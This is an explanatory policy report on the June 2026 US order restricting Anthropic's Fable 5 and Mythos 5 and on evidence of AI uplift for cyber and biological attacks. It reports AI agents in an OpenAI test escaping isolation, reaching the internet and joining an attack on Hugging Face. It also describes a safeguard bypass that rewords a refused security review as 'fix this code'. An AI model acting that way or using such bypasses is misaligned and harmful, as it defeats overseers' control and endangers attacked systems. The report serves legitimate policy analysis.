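# Restricting AI developers to prevent biological and cyber attacks by others

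## What does it mean to restrict a developer for misuse by others?

On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic, an American AI company, to bar foreign nationals from its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The government had learned that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company could not check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone; Fable 5 returned to the public on 1 July.

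The order was a pre-emptive restriction, which limits a model because of harm it might enable, before any has occurred. It was concerned with third-party misuse, which is harmful use of a model by someone other than its developer (the company that builds it and offers it to users) and against the developer's rules. The two kinds of misuse that matter most here are biological attacks, such as releasing an engineered virus, and cyber attacks, such as breaking into a power company's computers. The models concerned are mostly frontier models, which are general-purpose systems at or near the highest capability available at the time.

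### Hosted and open-weight models

How far anyone can restrict a model depends on who holds its weights, the numbers set in training that turn a request into an answer. The developer of a hosted model keeps the weights on machines it controls, and users access the model over the internet through an app or programming interface. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, so anyone can run and alter a copy. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists several options in between, including models that customers can partly retrain but not download.

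A developer that hosts its model can watch for abuse, cap the number of requests, cut off a user, update the safeguards or discontinue the model. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, point out that the developer loses all of these powers over a downloaded copy. They cite an experiment in which researchers undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, an older open-weight model from Meta, for less than $200 of computing. The developer also cannot take back copies that people have downloaded, and OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b has over three million downloads a month, according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026). Websites that distribute models can delete their copies, which Bengio and colleagues consider a significant barrier to casual misusers, but not to someone determined enough to look elsewhere. Developers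 can also try to plant identifying signals in the weights to trace altered versions, but these signals are harder to sustain once the weights are public, according to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026).

A government can, by contrast, have a hosted model withdrawn by administrative order at any time and without notice, as *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) observes of the June case. Most restrictions therefore affect hosted models, or the decision whether to publish weights in the first place. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), an early catalogue of ways to restrict a model after release, left out open models because the measures would be largely unenforceable for them.

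### Safeguards, jailbreaks and dual use

A safeguard is any measure that keeps a model from giving harmful help. Developers train the model to refuse dangerous requests. They also check accounts for patterns of abuse and run classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that screen requests and answers and block those that look dangerous. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model with different safeguards. Anthropic gave Mythos 5, which has fewer, to a small group of organisations that defend computer systems. It put Fable 5 behind classifiers. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) describes how these diverted requests touching cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. Anthropic set the cyber classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, as a margin for error.

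A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model, whether elaborate or simple, that gets past its safeguards. In an example from Bengio and colleagues, a user who wants to start a car without its key asks in one conversation how to reach the ignition switch and in another which wires to connect. A narrow jailbreak unlocks one specific behaviour, while a universal jailbreak unlocks a wide range of harmful help. Anthropic considers the Amazon finding less severe than either, a minor bypass that reached only requests inside the margin for error. The government thought it serious enough to cut off access, but Perez notes that the government disclosed no specific national-security finding, so outsiders cannot compare its reasoning with Anthropic's.

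Anthropic also maintains that probably no developer can make a model fully resistant to jailbreaks. It has an obvious interest in that view, but other evidence supports it: Bengio and colleagues report that one crowd-sourced project collected more than 60,000 successful attacks on leading models. If every model has jailbreaks, a regulator learns little from the discovery of one more. It learns more from how much better an attacker does with the model than with other available tools, which researchers call uplift. A related concept is marginal risk, the risk a model adds to what already exists. A jailbreak that produces only what an older public model would have produced adds almost no risk, although Bengio and colleagues warn that small increases can add up to a large one over successive releases.

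Removing dangerous skills from a model would also limit its legitimate uses, because many of these skills are dual use, meaning they are useful for both legitimate and harmful purposes. Both an engineer repairing a program and an intruder attacking it must first find a flaw. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* describes the June bypass as essentially a request to read some code and fix its flaws, which is ordinary work for a security team. In biology, an analysis of the weak points in a country's epidemic plans can help officials fix them or help someone trying to get past them. Blocking such help for everyone can leave defenders worse off than attackers, who may have other tools. Bengio and colleagues add that operators of critical systems, unlike attackers, need assurance that an AI tool is reliable before they adopt it.

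### The measures, from mildest to most severe

Governments and developers can choose from at least ten measures. The order below is rough, since a week's suspension may burden users less than a permanent block on one capability.

| Measure | What it stops | Who bears the burden |
|---|---|---|
| Request for information | Nothing directly; officials learn what the developer knows | The developer's staff |
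| Required testing | Nothing directly; it can expose dangerous abilities and weak safeguards | The developer, which gives testers access and time |
| Required fix | One known weakness | The developer, and users whose harmless requests the fix also blocks |
| Limit on one capability | The model's help with one kind of task | Researchers and defenders who do that task lawfully |
| Identity checks | Anonymous use | Every user who must show documents, and those who have none to show |
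| Trusted access only | Use by anyone the developer or government has not vetted | Lawful users outside the chosen group |
| Delayed release | All public use, for a time | The developer, and users who wait |
| Suspension | All use by those it covers, until someone lifts it | Customers who already depend on the model |
| Recall | All use, with no promise of return | The same customers, who must replace it |
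| Ban on further training | More capable models that do not yet exist | The developer, and everyone who would have used them |

Requests for information and required tests leave the model in use. The European Union's AI Act provides for both. Under *Article 91*, the European Commission can request documents from a developer, but must state its legal basis, its purpose and a deadline. *Article 92* lets the EU's AI Office evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, with access that can include source code. Neither measure stops attackers from using the model, so the value of both depends on what officials do with the results.

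Restrictions start to affect lawful users when they require a developer to fix its safeguards. To end the June dispute, Anthropic trained a new classifier that it says blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases. The classifier also flags harmless requests more often during everyday coding and debugging. A limit on one capability goes further because it covers a whole type of task rather than a single loophole. O'Brien and colleagues suggest filters that catch code resembling malware, or the genetic sequences of viruses. These filters would also apply to virologists with a sound reason to ask.

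Identity checks and trusted access limit who can use a model, rather than which tasks it will perform. An identity check alone admits anyone who can prove who they are, but it deters misuse by making it traceable. Trusted access means release only to vetted users, such as security teams. OpenAI combines the two. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports that individuals who want its less restricted cyber models must pass a government ID check and, since September 2026, sign in with a physical security key. OpenAI then considers the applicant's trustworthiness, intended use and ability to strengthen cybersecurity more widely. Anthropic began more narrowly in April 2026, when only about 40 organisations received an earlier model, Mythos Preview, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026). A list that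 short may leave out equally honest users, such as the only technician at a small hospital. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, accepts that tiers of access can be reasonable but asks who sets them, on what published criteria, and what recourse excluded users have.

Delaying a release is an old practice in the AI industry. OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages in 2019 so that people could assess it between stages. Governments can also ask for a delay. In June 2026, OpenAI held back the general release of GPT-5.6 at the US government's request, though under protest, Perez writes. Nobody relies on an unreleased model yet, so a delay disrupts customers less than interrupting access to a model they already use, but defenders can't use the new model in the meantime.

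Suspending an AI model takes it away from people who have already built on it. The June order was an export control, a rule that requires a government licence before certain goods, software or technology reach foreign persons, and it affected far more than Anthropic. The law firm HSF Kramer describes a suit against the government by Legion, a legal technology company, which alleges that losing the models significantly hurt its business because it has teams in Canada. O'Brien and colleagues had anticipated this kind of disruption. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay within 16 hours and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica within three days, before many people depended on either. Shutting down a widely used model, however, can break its customers' own products and, in some industries, lead to deaths.

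A recalled model, unlike a suspended one, is not expected to return, but people use the terms loosely. Anthropic called the June order a recall, although access returned in under three weeks. *Article 93* of the EU's AI Act allows the European Commission to ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. *Article 3* defines recall and withdrawal for AI systems, which are the products built on models. Recall includes disabling a product that users already have, and withdrawal means keeping a product in the supply chain from reaching the market.

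A ban on further training would be the broadest restriction, because it would also prevent uses that nobody has discovered yet. Toh and Jain come close to this by proposing a capability ceiling above which no one should build or deploy a system, whatever the terms of access. A training ban would not affect models already in circulation.

### Three neighbouring subjects

Punishing the attacker puts the burden on the person who did wrong. The June 2026 US executive order on AI partly takes this approach. Perez notes that it directs the Attorney General to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. Prosecution does not restrict the model or its lawful users, but it works only if the authorities can identify and reach a suspect.

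Liability means making the developer pay after harm occurs. A court asks whether there was an injury, whether the model contributed to it, and whether the developer was at fault or otherwise legally responsible. The prospect of paying damages may also lead a company to strengthen its safeguards before any harm occurs. Meanwhile, the model stays available, and the developer decides which precautions are worth their cost.

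Restricting a developer because others might misuse its model is most easily confused with restricting a model that acts harmfully on its own. In July 2026, in an internal OpenAI test with reduced safeguards, about 1,200 AI agents (models that carry out tasks by themselves) found a way to communicate when they should have been isolated. They reached the open internet, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Perez discusses the episode alongside the June order, which is useful because the remedies hardly overlap. Identity checks would not have prevented the OpenAI incident, because the user was the developer itself. Regulators need to study how a model behaves in both cases, but to assess misuse they must also estimate what other people will want to do, what other resources they have and whether they could carry out an attack. The same model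 can pose both risks, and a restriction adopted for one may do little to reduce the other.

### Why the burden is hard to justify

The main difficulty with a pre-emptive restriction is that it burdens a developer and lawful users for wrongs that other people may commit. The government usually does not know who the would-be attacker is, and that person may be abroad or may not yet have decided to attack, so it restricts the developer, which it can identify. The order affects everyone who uses the model, a group that Anthropic put at hundreds of millions of people in June, and almost none of them could have prevented the misuse the government feared.

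The main reason for acting early is that punishment and compensation are poor remedies for an epidemic or a long failure of the power grid. Bengio and colleagues call the resulting problem an evidence dilemma, because early action can entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed. Courts and regulators often approach such conflicts through proportionality, which requires a restriction to serve a legitimate aim, help to achieve it, go no further than needed and do more good than harm. Even Anthropic, in its statement protesting against the June order, accepted that government should be able to block unsafe deployments, and objected only to the evidence and the procedure.

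## How much do AI models help people attack?

### Measuring uplift

To measure uplift, researchers give the same task to people with an AI model and people without one, then compare how well they do. In a randomised controlled trial, researchers choose at random who gets the model, so a large difference in results probably comes from the model rather than from differences between the people. The group without the model normally keeps internet access, because an attacker would have that anyway.

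Much of the evidence on misuse has no comparison group. Researchers test models alone on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems. They also let models attack simulated networks, ask experts to probe them for dangerous advice, and study real attacks afterwards.

| Evidence | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | How well a model solves set problems | Whether a person could put the answers to use |
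| Simulated attack | Whether a model can carry out a long series of steps | Whether it would succeed against active defenders |
| Uplift trial | How much a model improves people's results | How newer models or more skilled people would do |
| Expert probing | Dangerous advice that fixed tests miss | Whether other experts would reach the same view |
| Report of a real attack | That someone used a model, and for what | What the attacker would have managed without it |

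The choice of participants affects a study's results. A novice has the most to learn from a model but may still be far from mounting an attack. A specialist may need help with only one step, and could do much more damage once past it.

A relative improvement also means little without the comparison group's success rate. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, asked people without a scientific background to write laboratory instructions for recovering a virus. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, people with AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing feasible instructions (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9) compared with people who had only the internet. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. Multiplying the odds by 4.7 would raise a 10% success rate to about 34%, but a 1% success rate to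 less than 5%.

The baseline also changes over time, because older AI models stay available, search engines add AI summaries, and software companies fix flaws that a model would once have found. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) describe having to block AI tools on both the network and participants' devices to get a comparison group without large language models (LLMs), the type of AI behind chatbots. Such a trial measures the help people get from AI as a whole. Restricting one new model removes only that model's marginal risk, which none of the human trials described below measures.

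### Attacks on simulated networks

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. AISI tested it partly with capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded in 73% of attempts at expert-level exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025.

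The other test was a simulated company network, where an attacker needs 32 steps to go from first scouting to full control. AISI estimates this would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview took over the network in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos Preview failed on a second network, which simulates an industrial control system. AISI later tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which took over the company network in six of ten attempts and the industrial network in three. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 took over the company network in three of ten.

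These networks were easier targets than well-run real ones. AISI gave the model access to each network and told it to attack. Nobody defended the networks, and the model wasn't penalized for actions that would have set off alarms. AISI concludes that Mythos Preview can attack at least small, weakly defended systems by itself once it has access, but AISI can't say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

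The tests also had no human comparison group, although this matters less for cyber attacks than for biological ones. If a model can carry out most of an attack by itself, someone with little skill can use nearly all of its ability. That person still has to choose a target, get the model into the network and get past any safeguards.

Models have improved quickly on these tests. AISI tracks the length of cyber tasks models can complete, measured by how long a human expert would need. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* reports that in November 2025 AISI estimated this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 AISI had shortened its estimate to 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then improved faster than that. It is unclear whether their results mark a new trend or a single jump.

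### Finding flaws and exploiting them

To break in through faulty software, an attacker has to find a flaw and then write an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of the flaw. Anthropic said Mythos Preview was far better at both. The research group Epoch AI examined the two skills separately and found much stronger evidence of improvement in writing exploits than in finding flaws.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks, most of which test exploit writing, into one index. Mythos Preview scored about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval: 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 scored about three months ahead (1 to 5 months). Some people had seen no difference between the two models, partly because they relied on results from an earlier, weaker version of Mythos Preview. Both models also scored close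 to the maximum on several older benchmarks, which hid the gap between them.

Mythos 5, which the US government restricted in June, improved on this only modestly, according to Anthropic. In a test by the security company Irregular of complete attacks, it succeeded 36.7% of the time, compared with 29.2% for Mythos Preview and 16.6% for Claude Opus 4.8.

The recent surge in discovered software flaws may reflect more searching as well as better AI models. *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes Mythos Preview finding and exploiting previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Epoch AI found that the number of serious flaws recorded by 21 notable organisations was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April 2026 and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic was offering up to $100 million in credits for using its models to secure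 software, so people were searching much harder than before. Earlier models might have found many of the same flaws on the same budget. The startup AISLE reported that even some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased.

Results from curl, a widely used networking program, support this more modest reading. Its maintainers had reportedly used several AI scanners before they tried Mythos Preview. The new model found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms, and the lead maintainer saw no evidence that it found more than the earlier tools. Curl is among the most heavily checked programs in the world, so the model might have helped more with a less thoroughly checked one. Epoch AI concludes that the model's advantage in this area probably lies in raising fewer false alarms and judging better which flaws are serious, which still saves people a great deal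 of checking.

Restricting a new model does little to stop people from finding flaws if older models already find most of them. It could do more to prevent attacks if the new model writes better exploits than attackers could get before, because they could use it to turn a published flaw into an attack before users install the fix. Epoch AI expects that wide access to models like Mythos would force companies to patch much faster to avoid a large rise in successful attacks.

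### Attacks that have already happened

Criminals and states already use AI models in attacks. In *5 Takes on Mythos*, the blogger foxphilip points out that the 2025 International AI Safety Report treated cyber risk as largely hypothetical, while the 2026 edition, by Bengio and colleagues, cites real incidents, including semi-autonomous attacks by state-level groups.

In November 2025, Anthropic said that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its coding tool to attack about 30 organisations and had broken into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that the model did 80 to 90% of the work, while people made a few key decisions. The model made mistakes, such as reporting login details that didn't work. Three months earlier, Anthropic had described a criminal who used the same tool to steal data from at least 17 organisations and demand ransoms.

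These cases show that attackers find the models useful enough to build into their operations, but the share of the work a model did doesn't measure its uplift. A state group could perhaps have hired more hackers or used ordinary hacking software, in which case the model mainly saved it time and money. The criminal may have gained more, if he could not have done the technical work himself. Nobody can rerun either attack without the model to find out. The accounts also come from Anthropic, whose models the attackers used. It has the best view of what they typed, but it has an interest in showing that it catches misuse, and it can't count attackers it never noticed.

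### Biology on paper

Biological attacks are much harder to test than cyber attacks. Researchers can let a model attack a copy of a company's network and see whether it takes control, but they cannot safely ask volunteers to make a dangerous virus. Instead, they study parts of the process separately, often with harmless substitutes. They also cannot check their results against a record of AI-assisted attacks like the one that exists for cyber. Human trials are better controlled in biology than in cyber, but cyber tests come much closer to a real attack.

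AI helps novices a great deal in written tests. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested 57 people with little experience of complex biology on problems they solved at a computer. Ten people from fields such as English and philosophy alternated between using AI and using only the internet. The other 47, who had science backgrounds and could program, mostly did one task each, either with AI or with only the internet. Participants had up to 13 hours for some tasks. Novices were 4.16 times as accurate with AI as without it (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87).

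The novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four benchmarks that had expert scores, but the comparison favors the novices because the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and no AI. The sample was small, some participants had previously tested AI models, and everyone knew which group they were in. The models often did better alone than with a novice, which suggests that many participants did not know how to get the best answers from them.

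Nearly 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting dual-use information despite the models' safeguards. Safeguards have improved unevenly since the early models. In tests of two models released six months apart, an expert at AISI needed 10 minutes to break the first model's protections against biological misuse and more than seven hours to break the second's. But AISI has found a universal jailbreak for every system it has tested. A novice would probably need far longer than an expert, so safeguards can lower a model's uplift in practice without removing the underlying knowledge from the model.

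In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI. Benchmark results could therefore no longer support the argument that models were unlikely to replace experts because they knew less. In a later test by SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, an unreleased model beat every expert. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that many benchmark tasks no longer reveal anything about new models. Recent gains were concentrated in difficult tasks that researchers think matter more for real risks.

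Attackers might also use a language model to operate specialised biological software, which normally takes expertise. Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, tested seven models as agents. Many scored around 80% on questions about which program performs a given function, but every model did worse when the questions included a realistic scenario. The agents could run two of the programs, though most did so inconsistently, and the leading closed models often refused. Biological AI tools themselves rarely have safeguards. According to BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a summary of the report by Bengio and colleagues, only 3% of the 375 tools surveyed had any.

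### Novices in a real laboratory

The largest public trial in a real laboratory found no significant benefit from AI. In the summer of 2025, Hong and colleagues recruited 153 people around Boston, most of them undergraduates and all with minimal laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with safety classifiers switched off. The other 76 used only the internet. Over eight weeks, participants worked alone on tasks that resemble parts of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers used a harmless virus, supplied the laboratory and materials, and judged samples without knowing who had used AI.

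Four people with AI (5.2%) completed the three central tasks, compared with five people without it (6.6%). The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, but with so few successes, the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore consistent with AI cutting the success rate by about three quarters, more than doubling it, or anything in between. The researchers had planned for success rates of 40.4% with AI and 18.8% without. At the rates they observed, a trial of this size had only about a 36% chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds of success.

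Forecasters had also expected a larger effect. Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 people with strong forecasting records, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virology experts for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?* Hong and colleagues report forecasts of 27% with AI and 12% without. METR, which helped run the trial, says several people lowered their estimates of the risk after seeing the results.

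AI did seem to help people get further through the work. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps, more people reached the step with AI than without it. When the task was keeping human cells alive, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference just short of conventional statistical significance. In an analysis added after the planned one, Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI makes success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62. That suggests a modest benefit, but the range includes the possibility of no benefit.

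Other laboratory evidence is more limited. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a pilot study at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States, had no more than ten participants. AISI says that novices in its internal studies could succeed at hard laboratory tasks with an LLM, and that those who used it more were more likely to succeed, but it has not published the numbers. Hong and colleagues, by contrast, found no clear link between how much people used AI and whether they succeeded at growing cells. Such a link would not prove that the model caused the success, because heavy users may also be more persistent.

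### Why good answers may not lead to laboratory success

A benchmark question usually contains the information needed to answer it, in an expert's vocabulary. A novice in a laboratory has to notice that something has gone wrong, describe it and judge whether the reply makes sense. In the Boston trial, 40% of people with AI never uploaded a photograph for the model to examine. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because video is better than text for learning to handle cells. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, which introduced a benchmark of 100 routine tasks in November 2026, notes that older benchmarks also use images chosen for scientific papers, whereas everyday laboratory work produces failed experiments and ambiguous pictures.

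Many scientists attribute the gap to tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that people acquire by doing a task rather than reading about it. Better chatbots would not help novices much if this were the only cause, but the chatbots' advice was also often wrong. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reviews the chats and laboratory notebooks from the Boston trial. It looks at a task in which participants first had to choose the right pieces of DNA, which they could do entirely at a computer.

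Sixty people with AI ordered materials for this task. The original analysis counted 56 as having ordered the correct ones, but many of them had also ordered wrong pieces. Only 33 used the right pieces in their last attempt, and only 29 of those also used a suitable method. Twelve people succeeded, so the success rate among those who started with a workable plan could be as high as 41%. Laboratory skill therefore seems a smaller obstacle than it first did, though Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that people who chose the wrong pieces or method might have failed at the lab work even with a workable plan.

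They also found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and cope better with poorly written questions. The Boston trial is therefore weak reassurance about current models, although only another trial could show whether better advice leads to more successes. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that the simplest route to biological misuse requires only basic laboratory skills. They base this on about 60 years of combined experience, their own and their colleagues', rather than on an experiment. The Boston results suggest that many beginners struggle even with basic skills, at least within eight weeks, and participants in that trial did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory.

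### Developers' own findings

Developers have been cautious about taking reassurance from these results. In 2025, several released models with stronger safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices make biological weapons, according to BISI. Failing to rule out a danger is a much weaker finding than demonstrating one, but it can still justify a precaution that places little burden on users.

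Anthropic has two thresholds for how much a model helps people make chemical or biological weapons. The lower one, for known weapons, is meaningful help for someone with a basic technical background. The higher one, for new weapons, is replacing the rare experts whose skills limit their development. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 could help people make known weapons but fell short of the threshold for new ones. It called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models" and thought that, without safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. It reached the same overall conclusion about the later Mythos 5.1, with some uncertainty.

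In an outside review, MCNAIR argues that the Mythos 5.1 finding relies too heavily on a few people. Fewer than ten experts may have taken part in the evaluations that mattered most, and only three gave feedback on chemical weapons. A few different experts might have reached a different conclusion. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in either finding, because calling a model dangerous can advertise its power and calling it safe makes it easier to sell.

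Larger trials would help, but they are slow. The Boston trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year, and AI companies released four new frontier models while participants were still in the laboratory. METR therefore proposes running such trials about twice a year and using quicker benchmarks in between. If a trial revealed a danger, the developer of a hosted model could tighten its safeguards, and a few months of higher risk might be tolerable where misuse was unlikely. METR notes that this plan doesn't work for irreversible releases.

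## What happened when the US restricted Anthropic and OpenAI models in June 2026?

In June 2026, the US government limited the release of frontier AI models for the first time. By most accounts, officials acted on a report of one jailbreak, not on an uplift trial or a benchmark. Much of the public record comes from unnamed officials and people close to the companies, who contradict each other on important points.

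### The launch of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Trust between Anthropic and the government was already low. The two were in a legal dispute over military use of Anthropic's models and had disagreed about who should have access to Mythos Preview. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave officials a list of 111 trusted organisations, which the administration approved. According to the Washington Post, Anthropic later added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said the company had quickly cut off a telecommunications firm when the government asked. The Post also reported that the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic spying agency, was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out.

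Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. It says that its staff, the US government, AISI and private testers had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards before the launch, and that none of them had found a universal jailbreak.

It is unclear whether the government agreed to the launch. One person close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had given notice several times and that officials did not object. Another told Reuters that the government had approved the launch. Both statements come from Anthropic's side. If the government did approve the launch, the later order would look much more like a reversal.

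### What Amazon's researchers found

Amazon has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and offers Anthropic's models to its cloud customers. Amazon researchers tested Fable 5 in the days after its launch and wrote a report on a way around the safeguards. The report is not public. The fullest description is in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, by Katie Moussouris, a security expert who read the report at Anthropic's request. She told The Atlantic that Anthropic was not paying her, according to an excerpt posted by Willison (2026).

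By her account, the researchers took open-source code with publicly known flaws and wrote some new code with deliberate ones. They asked Fable 5, Mythos and Opus, another Anthropic model, to review the code for security issues, and Fable 5 refused. When they reworded the request as "fix this code", it complied. After several manual steps, they had scripts that could test the repairs.

A repair also reveals where the flaw was. *'Fix this code'* (Kahn, 2026) notes that an attacker could use the same trick to find weaknesses. Someone could have Fable 5 repair another company's program, compare the two versions, and attack whoever is still running the old one. In most cases the attacker would still have to write the exploit, but Anthropic acknowledged on 30 June that Fable 5 had once produced code that demonstrated how to exploit a flaw. That code may be one of the test scripts that Moussouris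 describes, since one way to test a repair is to try the attack it should stop.

Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. It says Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot, could all identify the same flaws. Every model it tried, including several older ones, could reproduce the exploit. If these results are right, the marginal risk was close to zero.

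### From a phone call to an order

Herrera and Nolan report that on Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about something else. The officials encouraged him to tell the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. Jassy did so the same day, and added that he was also worried about the cyber capabilities of other companies' models.

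Other reports differ. The blogger thezvi, in *The Once And Future Fable #3*, quotes the Financial Times as reporting that Jassy spoke to officials on Friday and raised concerns about frontier models in general rather than Anthropic in particular. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five unnamed companies besides Amazon contacted senior officials between Thursday evening and Friday morning.

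A White House official said that the government checked Amazon's findings with the NSA and felt it had "proof", according to *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026). Officials then spent hours on Friday 12 June trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model, one of them told Axios. An Anthropic source described a much more abrupt demand, saying the government called at 1 pm and gave the company 90 minutes to take down both models, citing a national security threat without giving details.

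Officials said Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked for more time and information but would not commit to pulling the model. Bessent told him he was making a "bad decision". IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* quotes another official, who called the controls a last resort after hours of begging the company to cooperate.

The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 pm Eastern time. In it, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, and threatened criminal and civil penalties. Anthropic had disabled both models by about 10 pm.

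In his letter, Lutnick named the outcome he feared without explaining why Fable 5 made it likely, and Anthropic likewise says the letter contained no specific details of the concern. Two press accounts that seem to disagree about whether he explained himself can therefore both be true. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), relying on a copy that Bloomberg saw, reports that he gave no basis for the restrictions. Freifeld, working from a copy that Reuters saw, reports that he warned of an unacceptable risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or elsewhere would get the models.

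### Why everyone lost access

The order barred only foreign nationals from using the models, but it covered them everywhere, including in the United States. US export rules can treat sharing technology with a foreigner inside the country as an export (a "deemed export"). Blocking foreign internet addresses would therefore not have been enough. Anthropic would have needed to check each user's nationality, and it had no time to build a way to do so because the order took effect immediately. The order also applied to Anthropic's own foreign employees, some of whom needed the models for their work.

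Anthropic could have kept serving only those Americans whose citizenship it had confirmed, but it had no list of them, and a mistake could have led to criminal penalties. The worldwide shutdown was the company's decision, although the order left it little choice.

Lutnick may have intended the nationality rule mainly to take the models away from everyone. The Wall Street Journal, as quoted by thezvi, reported that Amodei told him on a call that evening that Anthropic could not keep the model available under these terms. Lutnick replied, "That's the point," according to people familiar with the call.

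The order also went further than the Amazon finding seemed to require. That finding concerned Fable 5's safeguards, whereas only vetted defenders could use Mythos 5. Thezvi argues that officials could have left Mythos 5 alone even if the jailbreak was real. He also relays reports that the administration refused Britain's request for an exemption. The refusal would have kept AISI, which had helped test the safeguards, from continuing its work on the model. Anthropic's older models stayed available throughout.

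### Two accounts of the dispute

The public heard the government's case mainly from David Sacks, an investor who advises President Trump and used to be the White House's "AI czar". According to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), Sacks wrote on 13 June that a partner trusted by both sides had found the jailbreak. He said the administration had asked Amodei to fix it or take the model down, and that Amodei had refused to do either. Sacks accused Anthropic of putting its consumer product ahead of safety. He also denied that the order was related to earlier disputes.

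| Question | Government's side | Anthropic's side | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| How serious was the jailbreak? | Serious, because it bypassed the barrier between the public and a cyberweapon | Minor, because weaker models could produce the same results | Moussouris read the report and agrees with Anthropic |
| Did Anthropic refuse to act? | Yes; Amodei would neither fix the flaw nor withdraw the model | It had 90 minutes and no details of the threat | Officials also recall Amodei asking for time and information |
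| What did the government base its decision on? | Its own evaluation of the risks | It shared only verbal evidence | No government evaluation is public |

Both sides agree that officials asked Anthropic to withdraw the models and that the company had not done so when the letter arrived. They disagree about whether this was a refusal. That depends partly on how much time and information Anthropic had, which only the people on the calls know. Sacks said his account was what he believed after talking to people inside and outside government, so he may not have heard the calls himself. Even thezvi, who thinks the jailbreak claim was baseless, argues that Anthropic should have taken Fable 5 down while it made its case.

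Anthropic's later fix gives some support to each side. The company produced a new classifier in under three weeks, which shows that it could at least reduce the problem, but not that it could have done so in an afternoon. Moussouris had predicted that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour and that any attempt would make the model worse for defenders. The fix did make Fable 5 less useful for ordinary programming.

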